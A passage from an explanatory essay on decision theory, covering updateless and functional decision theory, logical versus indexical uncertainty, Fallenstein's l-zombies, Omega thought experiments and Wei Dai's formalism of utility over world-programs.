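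*Operationalizing FDT* reaches a similar result through functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure everywhere the procedure runs or someone predicts it. In the paper's version, the agent disregards facts that depend on this output. Suppose a driver will rescue a stranded hitchhiker only if she predicts he will pay her once they reach town. When he arrives, he disregards the fact that he is already safe, and pays. But a digit of pi doesn't depend on anyone's decision, so the agent can't disregard it, and refuses to pay Omega unless it has made a separate commitment.

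The theory also has to distinguish working through a logical argument from reading the result on a calculator, a boundary its author calls "arbitrary and ugly". Nesov had already shown in 2011 how hard it is to separate the two. In Nesov's example, a student has to say whether a complicated formula gives an even or an odd number. Both seem equally likely. The student has an old calculator that is right 99% of the time, with random errors. It shows "even", so the student writes "even". Omega then describes the possible world in which the calculator showed "odd" for the same formula, and lets the student choose what Omega will write on the answer sheet there.

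Suppose Omega makes this offer only when the calculator shows "even". An updateless student should then have Omega write "odd", even though the student is 99% sure that the formula is even and its value is the same in both worlds, which makes "even" seem the best answer for both sheets. Before the calculator shows anything, the formula is equally likely to be even or odd, so a policy of putting "even" on both sheets will be right half the time, while a policy of matching each sheet to its own display will be right 99% of the time.

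The student learns from the display that this is a world where the calculator showed "even". The display is also strong evidence about a mathematical fact that holds in every world. The student has that evidence only because of learning what the calculator showed in this world, so a rule that allows updating on mathematics but not on which world this is doesn't determine what the student should do.

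The answer changes if Omega instead visits one world at random, whatever the calculator showed there, and offers to copy that student's answer onto every other sheet. Either way, 99% of the sheets are right on average. But copying gives a 99% chance that all the sheets are right and a 1% chance that all are wrong, while not copying gets 99% right for certain. An agent whose utility is the square root of the share of correct sheets prefers not to copy, with an expected utility of 0.995 rather than 0.990, just as it preferred the photon to the digit.

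Doing the sum on paper doesn't remove the problem, because a student might be no more reliable than the calculator, making a random slip one time in a hundred. In some possible worlds, the student would work through the same formula and write "odd". It therefore can't matter much whether the calculation happens inside or outside the student's head. The important question is whether the error could have been different in another world. A random slip could have been, but a mistake built into the student's method would give the same wrong answer in every world. Checking the sum makes slips rarer but doesn't rule them out, so anyone who wants to update only on calculations has to decide how reliable a result must be before it stops counting as an observation.

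## An agent that does not know which program it is

A student whose method of adding contains a mistake follows a different program from a student whose method is sound, and neither can tell by reflection alone which program they follow. Decision theorists who write about predictors often avoid this problem by considering programs that know their own source code. In *Three questions about source code uncertainty* (2014), Vladimir Slepnev asked how their theories could apply to people, or to programs that can't read their own code. He asked whether such an agent is uncertain about its own source code, whether that uncertainty, if it exists, is logical, indexical or something else, and what the mathematically correct way to handle it is.

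People almost certainly don't know their own source code. As one reader pointed out, anyone who did could upload their mind to a computer at once, given enough hardware. "Source code" here only has to mean a mathematical description from which someone could calculate what the person would do. Other readers doubted that a brain has source code, since it has no clean division between software and hardware and it changes as neurons grow, but this definition doesn't require a clean division or an unchanging brain.

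### What kind of uncertainty it is

Slepnev's readers disagreed about the second question. One called the uncertainty plainly empirical, because people could learn their own code with good enough brain scanners. Another thought it would become logical after a scan, because a person would then have the code but not know everything it implied.

A third reader described the uncertainty as partly logical and partly indexical. The logical part is that nobody can calculate which programs would have produced everything they have ever done. Someone who could would still find that many programs fit, because some differ only in situations the person has never met. Versions of the person in different possible worlds could run different programs and have had the same experiences so far, which the reader considered indexical uncertainty. A limit on the program's length would leave finitely many candidates,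 so the person might eventually narrow them down to one. However, a person living in a simulation couldn't assume that the size of their skull sets the limit.

Most of this disagreement is resolved by asking whether a calculation or an impersonal description of the world would settle the uncertainty. If only one person in a world has the agent's experiences, a full description of that world includes that person's brain, so uncertainty about which program they are is empirical. Uncertainty about what a known program will do next is logical. Uncertainty about which program one is can be purely indexical only if one world contains several people with the same experiences and different programs. When each candidate program belongs to a different world, Adlam would call the uncertainty superficially self-locating.

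Another reader proposed a separate, "introspective" kind of uncertainty. The best argument for it may come from someone who answered Slepnev's third question by doubting that ordinary probability could handle beliefs about oneself. We can calculate the probability that A and B are both true by starting with either one, and the results should agree. But suppose A is the statement "I am doing this calculation by starting with A". Then the order of the calculation determines whether A is true, which never happens with statements about eggs or digits of pi. This makes it harder for an agent to form beliefs about itself, but gives it no reason to want anything different.

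### From a digit of pi to a choice of reasoner

Uncertainty about which program one is suggests a way to treat logical uncertainty as indexical. Perhaps someone who doesn't know a digit of pi is really unsure which reasoner they are.

The argument starts from the premise that the agent is an abstract computation rather than a body. If two computers run the same program on the same input, they give the same output, so a single choice determines what both do. For an AI that knows its source code S, "the consequences of my doing X" can then mean whatever follows from "S outputs X". Critics reply that algorithms are only our descriptions of physical processes. There is also a reason to cooperate with an exact copy that doesn't require identifying the agent with an algorithm, which is that the agent's own choice is evidence of what the copy will do.

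Hamilton Fairley (2021), in *De Se Attitudes and Computation*, discusses a tension between computation and the word "I". A computation treats every instance of a symbol alike, but "I" refers to whoever is thinking it. If one copy of a program is in Reading and another is in Paris, the same input can make both produce "I am in Reading", although only the copy in Reading would be right. Hamilton Fairley suggests that a non-computational part of the mind could determine whom the thought is about. But an agent that identifies with the abstract computation is in neither city, so it can ask which computation it is but not which copy.

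Many computations fit what the agent has experienced so far. Some would answer "odd" if asked about the googolth digit of pi, and others would answer "even". When the agent reaches its own answer, it can rule out every computation that would have answered differently. On this argument, learning the digit is learning which computation one is, so a utility function that can handle uncertainty about location can also handle uncertainty about mathematics.

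### Four programs that differ on the next input

Two small models can test this argument. In the first, the agent knows it is one of four programs. Given a number *n*, each program outputs

$$n+k(n-1)(n-2)(n-3),$$

where *k* is 0, 1, 2 or 3.

| Program | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| *k* = 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| *k* = 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 16 |
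| *k* = 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 22 |

The agent has received inputs 1, 2 and 3, so its outputs don't yet show which program it is. If it outputs 16 on the next input, it learns that *k* = 2. The agent's uncertainty is purely indexical when all four programs run in neighbouring rooms, and the argument works in that case. If a programmer has instead picked one of the four to run, the uncertainty is empirical.

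The arrangement can also affect what the agent prefers, as it did with the doomsday devices. If someone will destroy every machine that outputs more than 12, running four different programs guarantees that half survive, while running four copies of one unknown program risks losing them all.

However, this agent has no logical uncertainty. It can easily calculate what each program will output on input 4, and the only thing it doesn't know is the value of *k*.

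Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, develop a general theory of agents with this kind of uncertainty. Such an agent assigns probabilities to whole *universes*, each of which includes a description of how the agent itself behaves. It then treats its own actions as evidence about which universe it is in. If *w*(*λ*) is the probability of universe *λ*, and *λ*(*a*) is how likely the agent is to take action *a* in that universe, then after taking the action it has

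$$w(\lambda\mid a)=\frac{w(\lambda)\,\lambda(a)}{\sum_{\lambda'}w(\lambda')\,\lambda'(a)}.$$

For example, suppose two players must each cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The agent thinks it equally likely that both players' programs cooperate 90% of the time or that both do so 10% of the time. If it cooperates, it becomes 90% sure that the programs are the more cooperative ones, so it expects the other player to cooperate with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it defects, that probability is 0.18. Its expected payoff is therefore 2.46 for cooperating and 1.72 for defecting. An agent that didn't count its own action as evidence would calculate 1.5 and 3, so it would defect.

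Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions approach the truth if it initially gives the true universe some probability. They also require the agent to give every action a positive probability, because it can't calculate what an action with zero probability would show. It can therefore treat an action it will not take as something another program would do, without imagining a contradiction. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) investigates a similar agent that uses the same rules to predict its actions and observations. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this design fails. The paper reports both positive and negative results.

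Ideal versions of these agents can calculate exactly what each candidate universe predicts. They can be unsure which program they are, but they have no uncertainty about the digits of pi.

### A known program with an unknown output

In the second model, the agent knows every line of its program, which calculates the googolth digit of pi and prints "odd" or "even". Ten copies run in ten rooms. The agent doesn't know what it will print, but it knows that all ten copies will print the same thing. Seeing "odd" therefore doesn't tell it which room it is in, and it already knew which program it was. Omega's bet on a digit also involved the difference between finding one's place among the possible worlds and learning what those worlds are like. A comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* illustrates this difference by comparing working calculators, which agree in every world,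 with boxes, which may be full in some worlds and empty in others.

Adding other reasoners to the list of candidates doesn't help. Reasoners that calculate correctly all agree about the digit, so learning the answer can't distinguish between them. Reasoners that make mistakes may disagree, but then finding out that you are one who answers "odd" doesn't tell you whether the digit is odd.

A defender could identify the agent with the function its code computes, meaning the complete pairing of inputs with outputs, but this would leave the logical uncertainty in place. Suppose one function always gives "odd", another always gives "even", and the agent doesn't know which is its own. It then doesn't know which of them its code computes, and that is a mathematical question that enough calculation would settle.

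Knowing its own code also makes it harder for an agent to think about its choices. If a program involves no chance, its code determines its action, so every other action is logically impossible. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein argue that a decision theory for generally intelligent agents that are part of their environment needs *counterpossibles*, statements about what would follow if something logically impossible were true.

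Ordinary "if" statements can fail badly here, because logic counts "if I do X, I will lose" as true whenever I don't do X. A comment on Jessica Taylor's *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* describes an agent that refuses X if it can prove that it loses if it does X. Let G be the sentence "if the agent can prove G, then it loses if it does X". If the agent could prove G, it could also prove that it can prove G, and hence that it loses if it does X, so it would refuse X. "The agent loses if it does X" would then be true because the agent doesn't do X. This reasoning establishes G, and the agent can follow it too, so it proves G and refuses X, however good X would have been. The usual remedy is to make the agent immediately do the opposite of anything it proves it will do, although this fails in some other problems.

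Suppose a robot reads that its code is A, does X, and later wonders what would have happened if it had done Y. Taylor answers that the robot's code would have been different, perhaps B, and it would not have read A, so the alternative is an ordinary possible world.

A critic worried that this world might differ too much from ours. Suppose a robot has learned from long experience that going left pays $10 and going right pays $5. In a world where its program went right despite that experience, the experience might be a fluke and going right might usually pay $100. The robot could then choose to go right because it had imagined that world. Taylor replied that it would be even stranger to suppose that going right was the best choice according to the same code and goal. The proposal only helps with the robot's own actions, because a different program can change which way the robot turns but not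 whether a digit is even.

### Adding impossible worlds

Adding impossible worlds to the agent's list would make the argument work for the second model, as with Omega's bet on a digit, because the agent would then learn which kind of world it was in by seeing "odd". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) describes an old disagreement about whether anyone can think of such worlds. David Hume denied that we can conceive of the impossible, and Hegel called this sort of view a prejudice of logic.

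Logically impossible worlds need unusual rules, even if we can imagine them. In standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so in a world with all of arithmetic and one wrong digit, the agent would both win and lose its bet. We could avoid this by not requiring every consequence of a true statement to be true in that world. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* uses a utility function over worlds that only have to obey the simplest rules of logic, and represents each world as an infinite string of bits.

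It attributes its failure to confusing uncertainty about which logical theory one is in with uncertainty about computations. There are consistent geometries with and without the parallel postulate, so someone can reasonably ask which of them describes the space they live in. But a finite calculation of a digit of pi has the same result in every consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic, so an agent's uncertainty about the digit can't be uncertainty about which of those theories it is in.

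Martín Soto argues in *On the use of impossible worlds* that impossible worlds are fundamentally a matter of belief, and that no objective line separates the possible from the impossible. If so, "I may be in the world where the digit is odd" means little more than "I have not ruled out that the digit is odd", and calling this uncertainty indexical doesn't explain it any better.

Not knowing which program it is might affect what an agent cares about. Wei Dai's puzzle about a paperclip maker and a staple maker, which led to Slepnev's 2012 discussion, shows how much could be at stake. If a certain digit of pi is odd, the paperclip maker controls the universe and can produce either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. If the digit is even, the staple maker controls it and can produce either 10^10 staples or 10^20 paperclips. Before calculating the digit, each would gain from a deal to make the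 other's product. For the paperclip maker, the deal raises the expected number of paperclips from 5 × 10^9 to 5 × 10^19.

The paperclip maker then calculates that the digit of pi is odd. If it keeps the deal, it makes no paperclips, for the sake of 10^20 paperclips in a world that contradicts arithmetic. One reader thought it should keep the deal anyway, because staple makers in other real universes would face the opposite choice and reason in the same way. But this is a reason to care about possible paperclips elsewhere, and it holds only if those universes exist. The puzzle also relies on paperclips having nothing to do with pi. If the agent instead wanted to collect true statements about that digit, it would be unclear what counted as success in a world where the digit was even.

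### Programs that nobody runs

A program that nobody runs is less strange than a wrong digit of pi, because it exists as a mathematical object and someone could have run it. In 2014 Benja Fallenstein used the name *l-zombie*, short for "logical philosophical zombie", for a program that would compute a person's thoughts if anyone ran it, but that nobody ever runs. By this definition, an l-zombie is not conscious. Fallenstein doubted that any l-zombies exist, since the universe is probably large enough to contain every possible human brain, but thought the idea useful for working out how to reason in a smaller universe.

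If someone ran an l-zombie, it would say "I am conscious, so I can't be an l-zombie", which seems to make the statement poor evidence. But if everyone reasons this way, everyone who actually has the thought is right, and the mistakes occur only in programs that nobody runs. Fallenstein thought this was a good enough reason to accept the inference, as long as those mistakes do no harm.

They can do harm if someone predicts what the program would choose. Suppose Omega, the honest predictor, tosses a coin that has a 1/1000 chance of landing heads. It tells you that the coin landed heads and asks you to choose between having it build an AI that benefits humanity and having it destroy humanity. Omega predicted your choice before the toss, and if the coin had landed tails, it would have done the opposite of the choice it predicted.

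| Choice after heads | Heads (1 in 1,000) | Tails (999 in 1,000) | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the AI | survives | destroyed | 0.1% |
| Destroy humanity | destroyed | survives | 99.9% |

A policy of choosing destruction on hearing "heads" saves humanity in 999 cases out of 1,000, but the choice looks disastrous once you have heard "heads". If the coin lands tails, nobody gives the program that input, but Omega's prediction still depends on what the program would choose if it heard "heads". A program that reasons "I exist and have heard 'heads', so the coin must have landed heads and I should choose the AI" therefore gets humanity destroyed if the coin lands tails, which is far more likely.

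In 2010 Fallenstein made an exception for coins tossed long ago. Suppose Omega tossed its coin a million years ago and would have turned the sky green after tails. Everyone has always seen a blue sky, so nobody has ever had a reason to commit to choosing destruction. Fallenstein later rejected this exception, because after tails the blue-sky version of you would be an l-zombie, and Omega could still act on the l-zombie's choice. Fallenstein added that you shouldn't feel cheerful about choosing destruction, since the only conscious person who makes that choice lives in the world that Omega will destroy.

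A second example involves a less terrible choice. Omega wakes you in the year 2100 and hands you a button that costs $1 to press. It does this only if humanity has flourished and it predicted that you would press the button, or if humanity has died out and it predicted that you would not. Suppose the two futures were equally likely and Omega's predictions are 99% accurate. Humanity flourishes in half of all cases whatever your policy is, and your policy only affects which future you get the button in. But once you have the button, pressing it would make you 99% sure that humanity has flourished, and not pressing it would make you only 1% sure, so pressing looks well worth $1 if you treat your action as evidence. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe treat their actions this way, so they would presumably press.

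Fallenstein also tried describing the update as a change in preferences. The agent keeps its original probabilities but assigns a utility of zero to every world in which it doesn't exist as a conscious observer. It still presses the button. But this rule makes the zero point of the utility scale matter, whereas in the standard theory it is arbitrary. Suppose Omega creates an agent only if it predicts that the agent will press a button. If the resulting world has a utility of 5, the agent presses, because 5 is better than the 0 assigned to not existing. Subtracting 10 from the utility of every outcome should change nothing, but the agent now refuses, because that world has a utility of −5 and not existing still counts as 0.

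Several of Fallenstein's readers objected that a program that is never run makes no claims, so no l-zombie ever wrongly claims to exist. Similarly, a calculator that nobody switches on never displays the sum of 6 and 9, however sure we are of what it would show. Scott Garrabrant replied that a decision procedure has an output even if nobody runs it, just as pi has a googolth digit that nobody has calculated. The objection is right about speech and thought, which have to happen at some time. But the case for choosing destruction requires only that there is a fact about what the program would choose, and that Omega can discover it.

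Another reader doubted that Omega could discover what a program would do without running it, because working out every step of a program amounts to running it. But a prediction may need far less detail. Someone who has seen a program turn 1 into 2, 5 into 10 and 100 into 200 can guess that it will turn 10,000 into 20,000, and Omega might predict a person's choice from what they have written. If Omega has to run the whole program, then someone inside the prediction hears "heads" even when the coin lands tails. You can't safely infer heads from your own existence in either case.

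To choose destruction, you need only care about the people who live if the coin lands tails, not about the l-zombie. Those people belong to an ordinary possible world. If Omega used remote digits of pi instead of a coin, and you had calculated them, those people would exist only in impossible worlds. You could then reasonably choose the AI, just as you could refuse to pay Omega $100 in the bet on a digit.

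## A utility function over a list of possible universes

An agent's utility function determines whether it counts people who would exist only if a coin had landed differently. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (2009) requires a designer to decide this at the start for every universe that might turn out to be real. The designer gives an artificial agent a list of computer programs, each a complete description of one possible universe, and a utility function that covers the whole list.

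### Choosing the output of an algorithm

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S. S knows its own code, receives an input X containing all the AI's memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. Any program that runs S on X will get Y at that step, which affects what the program does next. The choice of Y also affects programs that run other code in place of S, if that code always gives the same output as S. Dai treats the physical universe as a program of this kind, so preferences about the universe become preferences about how a program runs.

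Each program on the list is a *world-program*, and an *execution history* is one complete way it might run. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the rest exactly. The utility function *U* assigns a number to a whole list of histories, *E* = ⟨*E*₁, *E*₂, …⟩, with one history for each of the world-programs *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on. The agent also has a "mathematical intuition", *M*, which estimates how the programs would run. *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) is the probability that they would run exactly as *E* describes if S returned *Y* on input *X*. The agent returns the output with the highest value of

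$$EU_X(Y)=\sum_{E} M(X,Y,E)\,U(E).$$

For example, an agent that likes chocolate might have two world-programs on its list, *P*₁ and *P*₂, and face a left button and a right button in both. In *P*₁, the left button yields 20 pieces of chocolate if the googolth digit of pi is odd and none if it is even. In *P*₂, it never yields any. The right button yields 5 pieces in *P*₁ and 4 in *P*₂. The agent's utility is the total number of pieces in both universes.

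| Button | Pieces in *P*₁ | Pieces in *P*₂ | Probability from *M* | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 20 | 0 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Left | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Right | 5 | 4 | 1 | 9 |

The left button has an expected utility of 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 and the right button has 9, so the agent presses left.

### Which uncertainty counts as belief

The only probability in this calculation concerns the digit of pi. Dai's agent counts the chocolate in both universes, whereas an ordinary agent would also ask how likely each universe is to be the real one. *U* includes a caring weight for how much each universe matters.

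Vladimir Nesov described different world-programs as representing what the agent could learn by observation or by finding out where it is, and different histories of the same program as representing logical uncertainty. Empirical and indexical uncertainty therefore go into the utility function, and only logical uncertainty remains as belief.

Uncertainty about location disappears because S returns the same output wherever a program runs it on the same input. The driver who can't tell two junctions apart becomes one program that runs S twice, and S compares whole trips without needing the probability of being at the first junction.

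Scott Garrabrant similarly claimed that someone who would rather have a 99% indexical chance of a reward than a 1% chance can be described as preferring a universe in which 99% of their copies get it to one in which 1% do. He added that describing the preference this way usually makes little practical difference, because all an agent does with a probability and a utility is multiply them.

It does make a difference to selfish agents. *U* applies to complete histories, which include both gods, so a designer who wanted a selfish god would have to describe him in a way that didn't fit the other.

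In Omega's bet, the agent still pays after a physical coin lands heads. But if the bet is on a digit of pi, the agent refuses to pay once it has calculated the digit, because *M* then assigns the other answer a probability of zero.

### When caring weights behave like probabilities

Many agents care about how each universe goes, but not about which histories occur together. Dai points out that we can represent their preferences with a probability distribution over programs and a separate utility function for each program. The utility of the whole list is then a weighted sum,

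$$U(E)=\sum_i w_i\,u_i(E_i),$$

where *w*ᵢ is the caring weight of program *P*ᵢ. If we put this into the formula for expected utility and collect the terms for each program, we get

$$EU_X(Y)=\sum_i w_i\sum_{E_i} M_i(X,Y,E_i)\,u_i(E_i),$$

where *M*ᵢ is the probability of a history of *P*ᵢ, whatever the other programs do. This is ordinary expected utility, with *w*ᵢ in the place of the probability that *P*ᵢ is real. The chocolate lover who counts the total number of pieces chooses exactly as if each universe had a 50% chance of being real.

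The agent's weights never change, but its observations still affect what it does, because they affect which programs its choice can influence. Suppose three programs have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the agent receives an input that occurs only in the last two. If nothing in the first program depends on how the agent responds to that input, that program's term is the same for every choice and the agent can ignore it. The other two weights are still in the ratio 3 to 1, so the agent chooses as if it had updated to probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25.

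Dai demonstrates this with an urn that holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and scores the logarithm (to base 2) of the probability it gave to the actual colour. It cares equally about every order in which the balls might come out. What it says after seeing one red ball affects only the runs that begin with red, and in 4/9 of those the next ball is red too. If it says *q*, its average score on that draw is

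$$\tfrac49\log_2 q+\tfrac59\log_2(1-q),$$

which is highest at *q* = 4/9, where it is −0.991. Saying one half would score −1. An agent that updated in the usual way would also say 4/9, although Dai's agent still counts the runs that began with white.

The two methods give different results in Omega's game, where the term for the tails program depends on what S does after heads, so the agent can't drop that term.

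### Chocolate in two universes

Dai's formula does not require a weighted sum. One participant in the debate about the theory gave the example of an agent that cares about the product of the amounts of chocolate in two universes. Suppose the left button now yields 10 pieces in *P*₁ for certain, and everything else stays the same.

| Button | Pieces in *P*₁ | Pieces in *P*₂ | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
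| Left | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Right | 5 | 4 | 9 | 20 |

An agent that cares about the sum presses left, and one that cares about the product presses right. Pressing right doesn't by itself rule out ordinary probabilities. An agent that gave each universe a probability of one half, and whose utility in each was the square root of the number of pieces, would value the left button at 1.58 and the right at 2.12, so it would also press right.

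But an agent that gives each universe a probability and a separate utility function cannot match the product in every choice, whatever probabilities and utilities it uses. Suppose an agent can choose between two bets on an uncomputed digit of pi. The *matched* bet yields 2 pieces in each universe if the digit is odd and 1 piece in each if it is even. The *opposed* bet yields 2 pieces in *P*₁ and 1 in *P*₂ if the digit is odd, and the reverse if it is even. Within either universe, both bets give an equal chance of 1 piece or 2, so an agent that values each universe separately must be indifferent between them. The product agent values the matched bet at ½ × 4 + ½ × 1 = 2.5 and the opposed bet at 2.

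The product agent would also see no point in chocolate in *P*₁ if it knew there was none in *P*₂. This attitude is strange if only one of the universes exists, but if both do, it resembles a parent's wish that neither child go without. Dai's formula allows both agents, so it doesn't settle whether caring about the combination is reasonable when only one universe is real.

Dai suggests that a general decision theory should assume by default that every mathematical structure exists, as in Tegmark's multiverse, because we can't rule this out. He adds that an agent could care about mathematical structures directly, whether or not they exist physically. Such an agent would have no reason to require that structures coexist before caring about a combination of them.

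### Where the weights come from

Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) considers four accounts of the weights that an agent gives to possible worlds:

1. Only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which.
2. All possible worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one the agent is in.
3. Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each one is.
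4. All possible worlds are real, and the weights measure how much the agent cares about each.

Dai's main difficulty with all four is that the weights seem arbitrary. Before an agent has observed anything, its weights should express complete ignorance, but any particular set of weights contains some information. For example, an agent might favour universes that a short program can produce, halving the weight for every extra bit of length. But a program's length depends on the programming language. If a universe's shortest program is three bits shorter in another language, its weight is eight times greater there, and the agent can't tell from its observations which language to use.

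Dai leaned towards the account based on caring because people's values can be arbitrary, whereas an arbitrary belief seems to need justification. He acknowledged that this account might only add another hard problem to those we already have about values.

A reader replied that, if the weights are up to us, we might as well care only about worlds where everything goes the way we want. Dai answered that people don't care only about those worlds and that, for the same reason, they don't change their utility functions to give everything infinite utility. He asked whether the reader, if convinced that all possible worlds are real, would start putting all their money into lottery tickets. If not, he argued, they already care more about simple worlds. The reader thought this was a good point but recalled that wishing for things had never worked, which seemed to be evidence about the world and not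 about what they cared about.

The reader's example suggests the stronger objection that caring weights can't be mistaken. A gambler might give a weight of 0.99 to worlds where the next toss of a fair coin lands heads, and keep paying 95 cents for tickets that return $1 on heads. By his own weights, he expects a profit of $4 on 100 tickets, but in practice he can expect to lose about $45. We would normally say he is wrong about the coin. On Dai's account, he has made no error and has merely sacrificed worlds he cares little about, even if he has spent his whole life in them.

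Garrabrant, who later defended a view like Dai's, was asked why evolution would give anyone weights that favour simple worlds. He answered that minds evolve to think in terms of simplicity in worlds where that works. His answer explains why we meet few gamblers like this one, but it gives the gambler no reason to change his weights. Anyone who thinks the gambler has such a reason must believe that weights can be correct or incorrect.

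Favouring simple universes also faces a moral objection. Garrabrant imagined creatures in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules, and hoped that they would survive even if nobody ran it. But he cared much less about them if the rules took millions of bits to describe. A critic saw no reason to care less about people because their physics is uglier. Dai proposed treating everyone equally by spreading concern evenly over all infinite strings of bits that one could feed to a universal computer. If any string that starts with a certain 10 bits produces a simple universe, that universe gets 1/1,024 of the total, while one that needs 20 particular bits gets about a millionth. Each inhabitant of the more complex universe matters just as much, but a smaller share of the strings produces that universe. This answers the charge of prejudice, though the shares still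 depend on which computer is used.

### Trading weights against values

Even a complete record of an agent's choices wouldn't determine its caring weights. An agent with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 that values chocolate equally in both universes always makes the same choices as one with equal weights that values a piece in *P*₁ nine times as much as a piece in *P*₂. Savage's theory avoids this by assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Dai's agent doesn't need that assumption to make decisions, but without it there is no fact about how much of its concern for *P*₁ is like a belief.

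Whether the weights are beliefs or values matters when one person acts on behalf of another. Garrabrant asked whether an altruist should use their own probabilities or those of the person they want to help. Suppose you can buy a friend a ticket that pays out in *P*₁ or one that pays the same amount in *P*₂. The friend gives *P*₁ a weight of 0.9, and you give it 0.1. If the weights are beliefs, you might reasonably buy the *P*₂ ticket, because you think your friend is mistaken. If they are part of what your friend values, buying that ticket replaces your friend's values with your own.

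### Whether the agent cares which world is actual

Tyrrell McAllister began from a common description of Dai's agents, in which they care about each world in proportion to how probable it seemed to their builders and never come to care more about the actual one. He found it easy to see why someone would build an agent that pays Omega, but hard to imagine what the agent itself might be thinking. It could regard all possible worlds as equally real. It could believe that only one is actual but care about the others just as much. Or it could care only about whether its own act in the actual world is right, meaning that the act maximises a function its builders gave it.

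McAllister preferred the last description, in which the agent is like someone who follows a moral rule regardless of the consequences. Such an agent loses nothing it cares about by paying Omega, because all it wanted was to do the right thing.

Nesov objected that Dai's theory doesn't give each world a fixed probability. The probabilities in the formula come from *M* and depend on the choice being considered, while *U* applies to the whole list of histories. McAllister accepted the correction and limited his description to agents whose utility is a weighted sum. This excludes the product agent, which has no fixed degree of concern for *P*₁ because the value of a piece there depends on how many there are in *P*₂.

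Another reader pointed out that we could describe any agent as caring only about maximising its built-in function. McAllister replied that the description is particularly useful here because we can't explain the agent's behaviour by what it expects to happen in the actual world. A third reader saw no difference between an agent that regards every world as equally real and one that labels a single world "actual" but cares just as much about the others. This seems right as far as decisions go, since Dai's formula doesn't refer to an actual world.

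### Preference as a set of axioms

In 2010 Nesov proposed a more abstract version that doesn't require a list of programs. It starts with a mathematical theory, such as arithmetic, and adds two symbols, *A* for the agent's actual action and *U* for the actual utility. Here *U* is a number, not a function. Axioms define both symbols, and Nesov calls those that define *U* the agent's *preference*. The agent doesn't know either number but looks for proofs of statements such as "if *A* = 1, then *U* = 7". When its time runs out, it takes the action for which it has proved the highest utility.

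The definition of *U* doesn't have to mention the agent. Suppose it sets *U* equal to 5 + 2*B*, where *B* is the output of some other program that returns 0 or 1. If the agent can prove that *B* always equals *A*, it can also prove that *U* is 7 if *A* = 1 and 5 if *A* = 0, so it chooses 1. The agent has then discovered the utility function 5 + 2*A* without its builder having to supply it. A builder who preferred Dai's weighted list could define *U* as the weighted sum of the utilities of the programs' actual histories.

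All the agent's uncertainty is now logical, because the axioms already determine the value of *U* and the agent only has to work out how that value depends on *A*. This is why Nesov could compare calculating Omega's digit to finding out about one's own utility function. The builder still has to write axioms that pick out whatever is valuable, and it may be buried in a program nobody understands.

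The method works only if the agent doesn't know its own action until it acts, even though the axioms determine that action. If it could prove beforehand that *A* = 0, it could also prove any statement that begins "if *A* = 1", such as "if *A* = 1, then *U* = 1,000,000". It would then choose 1 to get the million, contradicting its own proof.

### What the mathematical intuition has to do

An agent needs probabilities as well as proofs when its utility depends on something it can't calculate in time. In the original chocolate case, it can't prove that the left button is worth 20 or that it is worth 0, so it needs a probability for each. Dai assumes that *M* provides these probabilities but leaves open how.

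A simple game shows how much depends on *M*. A world-program runs S twice, once on input 1 and once on input 2, and each copy returns A or B. If the outputs differ, each copy gets $10, and otherwise neither gets anything. Dai found that S might fail at this game, because when it considers returning A on input 1, it has no evident reason to expect B on input 2. He changed the theory so that the agent chooses a whole policy *f* before considering its input:

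$$EU(f)=\sum_E M(f,E)\,U(E).$$

A policy that returns the same letter on both inputs is worth $0, and one that returns A on one input and B on the other is worth $20. A fixed rule, such as taking the first in alphabetical order, chooses between the two $20 policies. Each copy then looks up its own input in that same policy.

McAllister replied that the original version could also win with a suitable *M*. On input 1, *M* assigns probability 1 to the other copy returning B, so S returns A. On input 2, *M* assigns probability 1 to the other copy returning A, so S returns B. Nesov objected that McAllister had chosen the answer first and then designed *M* to produce it, and that one could justify the worst possible choice in the same way.

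McAllister then showed that every version of *M* that meets three conditions wins this game. *M* must predict with certainty what each output would lead to, and it must predict correctly both what actually happens and what would happen if one copy's output changed while the other's stayed the same. Nesov doubted that it was reasonable to require certainty when nothing in the problem indicates what the other copy will do. He thought *M* should be a general method of reasoning that gives better probabilities with more computing time, not something a designer adjusts for each game.

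Nesov's criticism seems right, and it limits what Dai's division achieves. The division leaves only logical uncertainty as a matter of belief, but those beliefs have to include what would follow from outputs that S will never return. Even logical induction doesn't by itself determine which mathematical statements would be true if an agent's own algorithm returned something else.

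## Writing a utility function without knowing the laws of physics

Dai's agent needs a utility for every possible run of every world-program on its list. Suppose its designer wants paperclips. The designer can easily explain what a paperclip is to anyone who knows about wire and paper. But a program that simulates physics produces only a long record of numbers, which might stand for the positions of particles, the strengths of fields or something nobody has thought of yet. The designer doesn't know which program describes the real world, and couldn't pick out the paperclips in its record even if they did. The householder who measured comfort in caloric had the same problem on a smaller scale.

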